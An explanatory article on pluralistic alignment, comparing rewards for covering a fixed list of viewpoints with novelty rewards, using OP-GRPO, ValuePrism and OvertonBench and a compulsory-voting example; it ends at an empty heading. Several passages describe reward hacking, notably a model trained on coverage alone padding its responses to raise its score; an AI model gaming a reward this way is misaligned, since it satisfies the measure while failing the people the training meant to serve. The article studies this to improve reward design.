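# Rewarding AI for covering a fixed list of viewpoints or for finding new ones

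## What does it mean to reward a model for covering viewpoints?

A large language model is a program that generates text one short piece at a time, using probabilities learned from a vast body of human writing. People ask these models questions on which informed people disagree, such as how strict gun laws should be, whether a city should close streets to cars, or whether voting should be compulsory. An answer that argues for a single position hides that disagreement. Researchers in a field called pluralistic alignment want models to represent it.

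One method is to list, for each question, the viewpoints a good answer should contain, and then train the model with a score that rises as its answers match more of the list. This score is a closed-set coverage reward, and the list is its reference set. A novelty reward scores an answer well when it differs from the model's other answers or from an archive of earlier ones, so it doesn't need a reference set.

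Neither reward suits every question. If a model gives varied answers when asked for the capital of France, some of them are wrong. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that the value of variety depends on the purpose of the task, so that it counts as error where facts settle the question and as fair representation where people's values differ.

### An example: compulsory voting

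Take the question "Should voting be compulsory?" and suppose that a developer has drawn up the following reference set:

- Voting is a civic duty.
- High turnout makes an elected government more legitimate.
- People should be free to abstain.
- Compulsion adds uninformed votes to the count.
- Fines for not voting fall hardest on the poor.

The list omits the view of some religious believers, among them many Christadelphians and Jehovah's Witnesses, who object to taking part in politics at all. Failing to vote in Australia is an offence unless the elector has a "valid and sufficient reason", according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Electoral Backgrounder*. Stacks Law Firm, an Australian practice, explains that a belief in a religious duty to abstain qualifies, while a philosophical, moral or conscientious objection does not. The religious objection is therefore distinct from the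 freedom to abstain, because it may give an elector a defence that an appeal to personal liberty alone does not.

The religious objection is an unlisted view, meaning a viewpoint absent from the reference set, whether or not it has merit. The argument that voting should be compulsory because ballots use paper is also unlisted, but it has no merit. Nobody makes it, and its conclusion does not follow from its premise. A useful reward would score the religious objection well above this argument.

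### Training by reward

Developers first pretrain a model by training it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. At this stage, the model does little besides continue text. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about governors, executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, produced two sentences about Bush's terms in office. Further training usually combines imitating sample answers, adjusting to human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

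In reinforcement learning, a model generates a response without an example answer to copy, a scoring rule assigns the response a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The model being trained is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Because training moves probability from some responses to others, it can make a view so improbable that no user ever sees it, even though the model could still produce it. The reward usually applies to the whole response, so a response with four good arguments and one foolish one receives a single number.

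Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. If the policy generates four responses to the voting question that match one, two, three and four of the five listed views, their coverage rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The algorithm subtracts the group's average, 0.5, and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread, to get about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training then makes the two responses with positive values more probable and the other two less probable. If all four responses had earned 0.6, the reward would not have favored any of them, because only differences within the group count.

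A reward is at best a stand-in for what its designers want. A model trained hard enough to maximize it may end up reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. To limit this, developers add a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty to the training objective. The penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model, the one from which reinforcement learning began. A larger coefficient on the penalty keeps the model closer to where it started, and a smaller one leaves it freer to change in ways that raise the reward. The penalty protects the variety of viewpoints that the starting model already had, but it also discourages raising the probability of a view that the starting model almost never produced.

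### Three aims that go by the name of pluralism

*Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) set much of the field's vocabulary. It separates three things people may want from a pluralistic model.

Overton pluralism is the aim of presenting the whole range of reasonable views on a question in one response. A view is reasonable, roughly, if it has some evidence or substantial public support. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. On compulsory voting, an Overton-pluralistic response would describe every serious position, including the religious objection, without endorsing one. This requires long answers, and someone has to decide which views count as reasonable. If they decide badly, the result is false balance, where a fringe claim is presented as equal to a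 well-supported one.

Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully takes on a perspective that the user specifies. A user could ask for the outlook of a Jehovah's Witness and get the religious objection in a form that a Witness would recognise. The danger is that the model will stereotype, since a broad label can hide differences among the people it covers.

Distributional pluralism is the aim of having a model give each answer as often as people in a stated population do. In a 2016 poll in Belgium, where voting is compulsory, 49 percent of respondents favoured abolishing the rule. A model that matched Belgian opinion of that year would favour abolition in about 49 of every 100 sampled answers. It would also reproduce harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues note that for many open-ended questions, it is unclear whether anyone has data on how often each answer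 occurs.

Rewarding a model for covering a list of viewpoints is an attempt at Overton pluralism. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) used GRPO to train small models on such a reward.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field up to October 2026, classify research on two layers, the aim (in the three senses above) and the human reference (the people whose views define success). The reference can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as an age band. Their invented example shows why the reference matters. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80 percent of one group says yes, compared with 20 percent of the other. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still correctly predicts 50 percent for the whole population, but its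 prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

Of the 70 works in the survey, 29 stated both an aim and a human reference grounded in data. Some pursued several aims, so these 29 works yielded 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable pluralism and only 4 for Overton pluralism. All four Overton entries took a whole population as their reference, and none covered which views a particular country or subgroup supports. The counts depend on the survey's search and a single round of coding, so they do not prove that nobody has tried. The gap still matters for the voting example, because a list drawn from a general sample can miss an objection held mainly in small religious communities.

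### Variety inside one response and across many

In this literature, "diversity" can mean variety within a single response or variety across responses, which Dhingra calls intra-response pluralism and inter-response diversity. One can increase while the other decreases. A model that returns the same even-handed survey of six views every time has variety within each response but none across responses. A model that returns a one-sided essay every time, with the side changing from sample to sample, has variety only across responses. Overton pluralism, when the aim is a single comprehensive answer, concerns variety within a response, while distributional pluralism concerns variety across responses.

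Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that variety across responses can fall while a single response covers more viewpoints. They compared the pretrained Llama 2, a small Meta model from 2023, with its chat version, which was also trained on human preferences. Each model answered 434 short questions on controversial topics five times. The average word overlap between answers to the same question, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.17 for the pretrained model and 0.36 for the chat version, so the chat version's answers varied less. But they were about eleven times as long and tended to present both sides, where the pretrained model had mostly taken one. Length alone does not explain the greater overlap, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers had an overlap of 0.45 and were less than a quarter as long as those of Llama 2's chat version. Models have changed a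 great deal since, but a finding that training "reduces diversity" across repeated samples still may not apply to the single answer a user reads.

Judging responses one at a time can also hide a model's narrowness. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled newer models repeatedly on tasks with many valid answers. Given a theorem with many known proofs, models often returned just one kind. Gemini 3 consistently used induction, while GPT-5 tended to use Euler's theorem. No single response was at fault, since one proof is enough to prove a theorem, and the narrowness appeared only when the researchers compared many responses.

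To measure either kind of variety automatically, researchers often use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Cosine similarity compares the directions in which two embeddings point and equals 1 when the directions are the same. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured variety across responses by taking 50 samples for each model and prompt, averaging the cosine similarity over every pair, and subtracting the average from one. Within a response, a program can use cosine similarity to compare each viewpoint with the entries on a list. Fu and colleagues matched views to their reference set this way and found that phrases shared with the question could make different positions look alike. For example, two objections to compulsory voting,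 one based on scripture and one based on liberty, could share most of their words.

### Coverage and validity

For the inside of a response, Wu and Bodhwani define two quantities. Let H be the set of views on a question that people support or regard as defensible, and let M be the set of views in the model's response. Then:

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

The vertical bars mean the number of members in a set, and M ∩ H contains the views that belong to both sets. Coverage is the share of supported views that the response contains, and validity is the share of the response's views that people support. Statisticians call these recall and precision. Views match if they have the same meaning, because people can word the same view differently, and paraphrases of one view should count once.

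Every view in H has the same weight, however many people hold it. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention in its main measure. It illustrates the effect with a question on gun laws, for which the study found six distinct viewpoints among its American participants. A response that represented two of the six would have a coverage of 0.33, even if about two thirds of the participants held one or the other of those two. Equal weight protects small minorities, and it also makes each decision about what belongs in H more consequential.

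A poor response can score well on coverage or validity alone. One that lists a hundred positions may reach full coverage even though most of them are worthless, and one that gives a single uncontroversial view has perfect validity. Using both measures solves this problem, but only if H contains the supported views. In practice, a developer substitutes a reference set for H. Each view missing from that set then enlarges M without enlarging the overlap, so it counts as invalid unless someone judges it separately.

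The table shows the effect on three responses to the voting question. All three contain the arguments about civic duty, legitimacy and fines on the poor.

| Response | Coverage of the list | Validity by the list | Validity after separate judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three listed views only | 3/5 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| The same, plus the religious objection | 3/5 | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| The same, plus the argument from paper | 3/5 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

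The response with the religious objection is the most informative, and the one with the absurd argument from paper is the worst, but a closed-set coverage reward gives all three the same score. If the reward also uses the list to judge validity, the response with the religious objection ranks below the one with neither argument and level with the absurd one.

A novelty reward corrects this, but it can also reward bad arguments. If earlier responses kept to the five listed views, the religious objection is new and earns some reward. The argument from paper is also new, and it may well earn more because nobody makes it and it is further from anything in the archive. Measurements on reasoning problems suggest that this risk is real. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) estimated how many distinct kinds of response various models gave to the same question, then separated correct responses from incorrect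 ones. Incorrect reasoning accounted for much of the variety, especially in models that had only been pretrained. Compulsory voting has no answer key for separating good variety from bad, as those problems did, so a novelty reward needs some other test of which new views deserve credit.

Separate judgement provides such a test, and the table's last column shows its effect. It removes the penalty on the religious objection and does not change how the argument from paper is scored. Including the objection still does not raise the policy's reward, because the response without it also has perfect validity. It raises the reward only if the developer adds the objection to the reference set. Coverage is then 4/6 for the response that contains it and 3/6 for the other two.

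## How does a reward built on a fixed list work, and what does an unlisted view earn?

Fu and colleagues call their method Overton Pluralistic Group Relative Policy Optimization (OP-GRPO). It trains one small model to answer with many viewpoints even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. For an earlier system, described in *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) trained six small "community" models on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media posts. Each model comments on the user's question, and a larger model summarises the comments. That system needs no reward, but it has to run seven models for every answer. With OP-GRPO, a single model learns to cover the viewpoints during training, so every training question needs a list of them.

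### Where the lists come from

The lists began as ValuePrism, a dataset that Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues built with GPT-4 in *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023). They took about 31,000 situations that people had typed into an online demo of a moral-judgement model, such as "Using your friend's coupon for a purchase", and prompted GPT-4 to write the values, rights and duties that bear on each one. This produced 218,000 entries, about seven per situation, each with a short explanation, and cost $1,044. The researchers thought they could write more accurate lists themselves but that GPT-4's lists were often broader.

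Three crowdworkers then rated each entry in a tenth of the dataset, and 91 percent of the entries got a good rating from all three. The crowdworkers were also invited to add anything missing, and did so 0.35 percent of the time. In a second study, 613 Americans of varied backgrounds were asked whether they had a perspective that the entries for 100 of the situations left out. They reported one 30 percent of the time. Both figures are poor estimates of how many valid views GPT-4 omitted. Many of the people who reported a missing perspective wrote only "Yes", or wrote something that did not fit the categories of value, right and duty, and the crowdworkers' main job was to judge whether the existing entries were reasonable.

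Fu and colleagues then removed redundant entries from the dataset. They turned each entry into a sentence of the form "In the perspective of [name], [explanation]" and found that more than half of the situations had at least one redundant entry. For instance, a right to property and a duty to respect property can express the same objection to theft. The researchers used an embedding model to flag pairs of entries with a cosine similarity above 0.65, then had Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, check each flagged pair three times. If at least two verdicts were "duplicate", they removed one of the entries.

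This left some lists with fewer than five views. The researchers dropped situations with only one or two views and had Qwen3-14B write enough new ones to bring those with three or four up to five. Human annotators reviewed and lightly edited the additions. The cleaned set, OP-V2, has 30,781 situations, and the share of lists without duplicates rose from 48.0 to 90.8 percent.

The paper calls these entries "human reference perspectives", though language models wrote them and people reviewed only some of them. Wu and Bodhwani ask that an Overton-pluralistic system cover viewpoints whose relevance or defensibility people have supplied or confirmed. The ratings of ValuePrism partly meet that requirement for the entries on the lists, but not for views that GPT-4 never wrote down.

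### Matching a response to its list

A policy trained with OP-GRPO writes each response in two parts. A marked block states the viewpoints one by one in the sentence template, and a summary then presents them to users in ordinary prose. A program computes coverage from the block.

To teach this format, Fu and colleagues first had Qwen3-14B write 16,000 sample responses from the reference views, then trained each model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning therefore started from a model already trained to produce views from the lists, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to that model.

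To help the program tell apart viewpoints that share many words, Fu and colleagues tuned an embedding model on 15,328 triplets, each made up of a viewpoint, a redundant variant of it and a distinct viewpoint. In essence, the tuning minimises this quantity for every triplet:

margin + similarity(viewpoint, distinct viewpoint) − similarity(viewpoint, variant)

The quantity falls as the variant moves closer to the original and the distinct viewpoint moves away.

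Matching then takes four steps:

1. The program replaces frequent words from the question with placeholders, so that "compulsory" and "voting" don't make every pair look alike.
2. It computes the similarity of every view in the response to every view on the list.
3. It takes the most similar pair and accepts it if the similarity is at least 0.70.
4. It removes both members of that pair and repeats the search until no remaining pair reaches 0.70.

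Each listed view can earn credit only once, and each view in the response can earn credit for only one listed view. Without this rule, several sentences could be matched to the same listed view, leaving the ones they actually express unmatched.

Fu and colleagues chose the threshold by testing values from 0.65 to 0.80 on paraphrases of listed views, where they knew the right pairings. At 0.70, the program got every pairing for a question right 94.4 percent of the time. Its accuracy was 99.0 percent when the response had no more views than the list, and 86.7 percent in tests with three listed views and three to five candidates. The second condition is closer to what happens with an unlisted view, which should stay unmatched. The four language models they tried as matchers did worse. The best reached 81.6 percent and took about 16 times as long, a serious drawback when training has to score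 many responses to each question.

### From matches to a reward

The reward has three parts: coverage, uniqueness and format.

coverage rate = listed views matched / all listed views

uniqueness rate = distinct views in the response / all views in the response

reward = 1.5 × coverage rate + 0.3 × uniqueness rate + format score

To calculate the uniqueness rate, the program compares the response's views with one another and merges those that are too similar. The format score is at most 0.2. A response earns it by using the markers correctly, following the sentence template and repeating the viewpoints' names in the summary. Near-duplicate lines lower the format score by 0.2, but not below zero.

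GRPO turns these rewards into advantages, the standardised scores calculated in the earlier voting example. Every token (often a word or part of one) in a response gets the same advantage. For each token, the algorithm divides its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average of these products, minus the KL penalty. The algorithm also clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability too far in one update.

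### What the religious objection earns

The earlier list of five views on compulsory voting omits the religious objection. Suppose the policy samples five responses, the views within each one are distinct, and all five have the same format score, which can then be left out. The first response matches four of the five listed views, so it earns 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.5.

| Response | Coverage rate | Reward | Advantage |
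|---|---|---|---|
| Four listed views | 4/5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| The same four, plus the religious objection | 4/5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| The same four, plus the argument from paper | 4/5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Three listed views, plus the religious objection | 3/5 | 1.2 | −1.58 |
| All five listed views | 5/5 | 1.8 | 1.58 |

The average reward is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.19. Adding the religious objection to four listed views adds nothing to the reward, and neither does adding the argument from paper. Replacing a listed view with the objection lowers the reward by 0.3.

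The formula contains no penalty for unlisted views, but this update still pushes the religious objection toward being less probable. The objection appears in two responses, with advantages of zero and −1.58, so the only direct push on it is downward. This happens because it took a place that a listed view could have filled. In another group, the result could be the opposite. A response with all five listed views and the objection would also earn 1.8, and the update would make everything in that response more probable, including the objection. The same would be true of the argument from paper if it appeared there.

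In the actual training runs, Fu and colleagues replaced the linear terms with steps, which they call ladder-style rewards:

| Coverage rate | Coverage reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| Above 0, below 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 or more | 1.5 |

The uniqueness reward also has steps. It is 0.3 if all the views are distinct, 0.2 if the rate of distinct views is above 0.8 but below 1, 0.1 if it is above 0.6 and up to 0.8, and zero otherwise. The steps are meant to stop small fluctuations in similarity from changing the reward.

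With five listed views, a response that matches four gets the full 1.5 for coverage. Four of the responses in the example now earn 1.8, with an advantage of 0.5 each, while the response with only three listed views earns 1.5 and has an advantage of −2. The fifth listed view adds nothing, so a response with all five could replace one of them with the religious objection without losing reward. On a list of ten, a response could leave out two. The steps therefore allow some unlisted views, but the policy earns nothing extra for including a valid one.

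One exception to the rule that an unlisted view earns nothing occurs when a response repeats itself. Suppose a response contains four listed views and states one of them twice. Four of its five sentences are distinct, so the linear formula gives it 1.2 + 0.24 = 1.44. Adding any unlisted view makes five of six sentences distinct and raises the reward to 1.45. With the steps, the reward rises from 1.6 to 1.7. In both cases, deleting the repeated sentence would raise the reward more than adding the unlisted view.

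Matching errors can also raise the reward for a response that includes the objection. If a response leaves out the listed view about the freedom to abstain but says that believers should be free to stay away from the polls, its similarity to that view might exceed 0.70. The program would then credit the response with an argument from personal liberty that it never made. If the response also covered three other listed views, its linear reward would be 1.5 instead of 1.2.

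The same resemblance can also lower the reward. If a response has four listed views, including the freedom to abstain, and adds the religious objection, the program might merge the objection with the freedom to abstain as duplicates. The uniqueness rate would fall to 4/5 and the linear reward to 1.44, less than the response would have earned without the objection. The argument from paper is less like any other view, so it is less likely to be penalised this way. A valid view that differs subtly from a listed one can therefore earn less than an absurd view.

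### Results on the lists and on people's own views

Fu and colleagues tested their models on 2,000 OP-V2 questions, using an entailment model to estimate the probability that a response implied the views on the list. They also used the 60 questions of OvertonBench, the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which compares responses with opinions that American participants wrote themselves. The entailment score runs from 0 to 100 and the OvertonBench score from 0 to 1.

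| System | Entailment score on OP-V2 | Score on OvertonBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, plain prompt | 21.0 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| *Modular Pluralism*, as rebuilt by Fu and colleagues | 39.2 | 0.389 |

On OP-V2, training more than doubled the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, and put it eight points above OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Part of that lead probably comes from learning what sort of viewpoint the lists contain, since the test and training lists come from the same dataset. The prompt for GPT-5.4 suggested historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints, while GPT-4 had written the lists as values, rights and duties. One sample response from a trained model,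 about playing video games when there is no work to do, includes a "Right to privacy", a "Duty to self-care" and a "Duty to contribute", which closely match ValuePrism's style.

The size of the lead also depends on the entailment model. When Fu and colleagues used a different one, *Modular Pluralism* scored 26.0 on questions with ten listed views, and the three small models trained with OP-GRPO scored 24.0, 25.8 and 27.1.

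On the OvertonBench questions, GPT-5.4 scores higher, 0.441 to 0.428. The other model's eight-point lead on machine-written lists therefore did not become a lead on views that people had expressed, but this is only weak evidence that GPT-5.4 represents people better. Over 60 questions, the average gap of 0.013 adds up to about 0.8, less than the difference between covering every viewpoint and covering none on a single question. In the original benchmark, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found average scores of 0.35 to 0.41 for eight models, and their leaderboard has columns for 95 percent intervals and p-values. Fu and colleagues report neither for this comparison.

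The researchers also changed what the score measures. Under the original instructions, the judge, a language model that rates each response, assesses whether a participant would feel that the response as a whole represents their view. Under the revised instructions, it assesses whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches their view. This suits a response meant to include many views, and the researchers describe it as an adjusted setting, but 0.428 can't be compared with the original benchmark's scores as a result.

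The reversal can't be attributed to unlisted views either, because the two tests differ in their questions, in who wrote the views and in how they score a match, and GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-8B differ in much more than their training on lists. A direct test would train two copies of one model, one of them with certain views removed from its lists, and check whether those views became rarer in that copy's answers. Fu and colleagues did not run that experiment.

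The OvertonBench results do support a different claim, that training on lists teaches a habit of giving several views that carries over to questions outside ValuePrism. All four models trained with OP-GRPO scored higher than the same models without that training when prompted for several perspectives, and Qwen3-8B gained 0.091. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the reward, because the comparison doesn't include models that had only imitated the 16,000 sample responses. But on OP-V2, the entailment score of the summaries kept rising during reinforcement learning, so imitation was probably not the whole cause.

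### What the uniqueness term does

An extra view can never lower coverage and might match one on the list, so rewarding coverage alone encourages longer responses. Fu and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model, without the uniqueness term. After about 20 training steps, its responses kept getting longer, while those of the model trained with the term settled at a stable length. Fu and colleagues describe the growth as reward hacking.

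They also varied the weights. The table gives results on questions with five and with ten listed views:

| Coverage weight : uniqueness weight | Entailment score, five / ten views | Uniqueness score, five / ten views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 53.9 / 42.1 | 91.4 / 89.8 |
| 5 : 1 (the chosen setting) | 54.6 / 42.3 | 97.7 / 98.0 |
| 3 : 1 | 48.8 / 37.1 | 98.5 / 98.7 |
| 1 : 1 | 43.7 / 32.0 | 99.0 / 99.2 |

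A small uniqueness term removed most of the repetition without reducing coverage. A larger one added little further uniqueness and lowered the entailment score, by about ten points when the weights were equal.

The linear formula suggests one reason the weights matter. Suppose a response includes four of the five listed views on voting, and the program would treat the fifth as a duplicate of one already there. Adding the fifth view raises the coverage rate by 0.2 and lowers the uniqueness rate by 0.2. With a weight of 1.5 on coverage and 0.3 on uniqueness, the response gains 0.3 and loses 0.06. With equal weights, the gain and loss cancel, so the policy has no reason to add the fifth view, even though it is on the list. A response with only one view already has a perfect uniqueness rate.

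The paper calls this term "group perspective uniqueness", but it compares only the views within one response, not those in other responses to the same prompt or in an archive of earlier ones. If the policy gave the same five listed views every time, each response would still earn the full 0.3. Increasing the term's weight would not make it reward novelty, because it rewards views for differing from each other, not for departing from the list.

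The matcher affected the score even more than the weights did. Qwen2.5-3B scored 54.6 on questions with five listed views when the matcher used both the tuned similarity model and one-to-one matching. It scored 42.0 without the tuning, 39.4 without one-to-one matching, and 30.1 without either.

### The case for keeping coverage dominant

Fu and colleagues argue that coverage should get most of the weight because Overton pluralism is about the views of real people, and that uniqueness should only prevent repetition. This is a sound choice within their reward, because the list is the only component with any connection to what people think. The argument from paper satisfies the uniqueness and format terms as well as a serious argument does, so giving those terms more weight would not improve validity.

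The choice depends on the quality of the list, though, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that ValuePrism may favour the values of majority groups and that models trained on it may inherit the bias. Sorensen and colleagues had raised the same concern. Their study of 613 Americans is mildly reassuring, because after correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant differences between demographic groups in how often people agreed with the entries or reported a missing perspective.

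Some individual entries did divide people. One entry, about giving food or shelter to a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, cited a duty to protect life. It drew agreement from 16 of 17 liberals and 7 of 17 conservatives. A sample of 613 is too small to show much about a group as small as the Christadelphians.

*Modular Pluralism* offers a way to include such a group's views without first writing them down. A developer can train a new community model on the group's own writing and add it to the system. When Feng and colleagues added models for the cultures of different continents to their original six, the share of ValuePrism entries that a ChatGPT-based system covered rose from 29 to 38 percent. The developer still has to notice that a community is missing and find enough of its writing, and a hateful group could be added in the same way. The test measured coverage against ValuePrism's lists,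 so a valid view that GPT-4 had left out of them would not have raised the score.

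## How much real disagreement does a list leave out?

Nobody has a complete list of the views people hold on a contested question, so researchers can only estimate what a given list omits. Poole-Dayan and colleagues pooled the answers of eight models, and the pooled answers still missed about 31 percent of the viewpoints they had found in a survey of Americans. The survey had gaps too, because about 60 people answered each question, and a sample of that size will more often than not miss a view that one person in a hundred holds.

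Wu and Bodhwani point out that a benchmark can measure coverage only against the viewpoints its collection method reveals. They want designers to name the population they sampled and record who judged each view reasonable.

### Lists from models, debate sites and Reddit

The cheapest way to make a list of viewpoints is to ask a language model for one, as Sorensen and colleagues did with GPT-4 for ValuePrism. The list then leaves out viewpoints that the model rarely writes.

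Debate websites offer lists that people wrote. On Kialo, users break a question down into short arguments for and against. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) took 762 of these arguments on 100 topics, with 4 to 18 per topic and almost equal numbers on each side. It also gathered up to 1,800 Reddit comments per topic and used embeddings to find the five most similar to each argument. GPT-4o then wrote five longer versions of every argument, each in the style of one of those comments.

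This produced 3,810 passages but no new opinions, because the search selected Reddit comments that resembled arguments already on the list, and GPT-4o was told to keep the original stance. That suits the dataset's purpose of testing whether models can count and match the opinions in a passage. But as a reference set, it would lack any argument that Kialo's users had not posted. The division into pros and cons also leaves no obvious place for a compromise, or for the view that the question is badly posed.

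In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) use Reddit discussions, which are messy and close to ordinary argument. Their dataset, WildSCOPE, contains about 1,200 threads from forums on politics, economics and personal moral conflicts. Their evaluation method, PluralEval, splits a thread's comments into single opinions, groups those that express the same view, and summarises each group. A language model then judges which summaries a response expresses. The researchers found that models cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief of their own.

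Peer reviewers asked how reliable the matching was. Mundada and colleagues replied with a check of 100 pairs, in which the language model agreed with human raters 80 percent of the time. Most of its errors were lenient, crediting a response with an opinion when the response expressed a subtly different one on the same topic. They argue that comparisons between models still hold, since the leniency affects every model. But the absolute coverage figures are probably too high, and the matching is most likely to miss fine distinctions, such as that between a religious and a libertarian objection to compulsory voting.

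A reviewer also wanted evidence that higher scores match what people perceive as pluralism. Mundada and colleagues answered that annotators would first need to know all the viewpoints in the crowd, which is hard to arrange. Checking a list of viewpoints is therefore difficult for much the same reason as making one.

A list from Reddit leaves out people who don't post there. Another reviewer noted that the site's users are disproportionately male, and the researchers agreed to present their results as specific to the platform. Religious believers who avoid politics altogether seem especially unlikely to explain themselves in a politics forum.

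### OvertonBench: a list built from votes

A survey can reach people who would not have volunteered an opinion. For OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 English-speaking people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. The sample resembled the country in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the survey's 60 questions, 15 were political and came from Model Slant, a study of how politically biased people find models' answers. The other 45 covered subjects such as family, work and religion, and came from PRISM, a dataset of questions that people in many countries asked models.

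Each participant answered three questions. For each one, they did three things:

1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read the answers of eight models and rated how well each represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

An algorithm adapted from Pol.is, an online tool for mapping opinion, then grouped participants who voted alike. It treats each person's votes as a position in space and assigns people to the nearest group centre. It also splits off people who are far from every centre and merges groups that are close together, so the researchers did not have to choose the number of groups in advance. They tried many settings for each question and kept the one that separated the groups best. The political questions had 9.6 groups on average and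 the others 7.1.

Each group counts as one viewpoint. A model's answer covers that viewpoint if the group's members rate the answer at least 4 on average. The model's score is the share of viewpoints covered, averaged over the questions.

This method lets people decide which statements they agree with and whether an answer represents them, while OP-GRPO uses a similarity threshold for both judgements. The groups reflect real differences, since participants approved 85 percent of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49 percent of those from other groups. The 49 percent approval rate also shows how much the groups overlap.

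Grouping participants by their votes can still hide views that some of them hold. A religious objector and a libertarian might both approve every statement against compulsory voting, for different reasons, and land in the same group. The groups also depend on which statements participants can vote on. Early participants had few or no statements from others to vote on, so the researchers supplied some. A GPT model wrote the supplied statements for the 45 PRISM questions.

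A small sample can also miss less common views. If a share *p* of the population holds a view, the chance that nobody in a random sample of *n* people holds it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 60 people per question, the chance of missing a view is about 5 percent if 5 percent of the population holds it, 55 percent if 1 percent holds it, and 94 percent if 0.1 percent holds it. A survey needs about 300 people per question to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one person with a view held by 1 percent of the population.

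### What the scores measure

In the earlier example about gun laws, an answer covered two of six viewpoints. A real answer by OpenAI's o4-mini had the same result. It satisfied people who wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, about 61 percent of participants, and people with a mixed position, about 5 percent. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compute a score that weights each group by its size, and o4-mini got 0.66 on it instead of 0.33.

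The other seven models scored zero on both measures. Their answers about gun control probably mentioned the case for stricter laws, but in a way that did not make its supporters feel represented.

The results over all 60 questions were as follows:

| Answers scored | Every viewpoint counts equally | Viewpoints weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|
| One model at a time (range over eight models) | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43–0.53 |
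| Imaginary answer covering one viewpoint per question | 0.169 | not reported |
| Imaginary answer covering only the largest viewpoint | not reported | 0.524 |
| All eight models pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |

DeepSeek V3 was the only model to score higher than the hypothetical answer that satisfies just the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more within a large group, which makes a mean of 4 harder to reach. If so, low scores partly reflect disagreement within groups about what counts as being represented.

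The pooled figure is the most relevant to lists written by models. It counts a viewpoint as covered if at least one of the eight answers reached the threshold, and 31 percent of viewpoints were still not covered. A model-written list would probably omit fewer, because each model gave only one answer, and an answer can mention a view without satisfying the people who hold it. But the comparison can't count views that the survey also missed, and those are rarer views that models may be even less likely to produce.

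No model was best throughout. On the political questions, o4-mini had the highest score (0.358) and DeepSeek V3 the lowest (0.219). On the PRISM questions, DeepSeek V3 came first (0.492) and o4-mini was second from last (0.395). A model's score on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to its score on another. All eight models are also old by now, and the newest dates from 2025.

### Neutral answers and coverage

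Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether politically neutral answers cover more views, using the seven models and 15 questions that their benchmark shared with Model Slant, a study in which people compared pairs of answers for political bias. A slant score of zero means people saw a model as neutral, and a negative score means they saw it as favouring Democrats. All seven models had negative scores.

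The correlation between slant score and coverage was −0.41. Every slant score was below zero, so a higher score means a more neutral model. The negative correlation therefore means that more neutral models tended to have lower coverage. The researchers suggest that an answer can seem neutral by offering one generic, centrist position and leaving out minority views. An answer with many positions may strike readers as biased because it includes some they dislike.

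Seven models are too few to establish this. If slant and coverage were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would turn up about 36 percent of the time. Still, the result is a reason not to use perceived neutrality as a substitute for coverage.

### The automated judge

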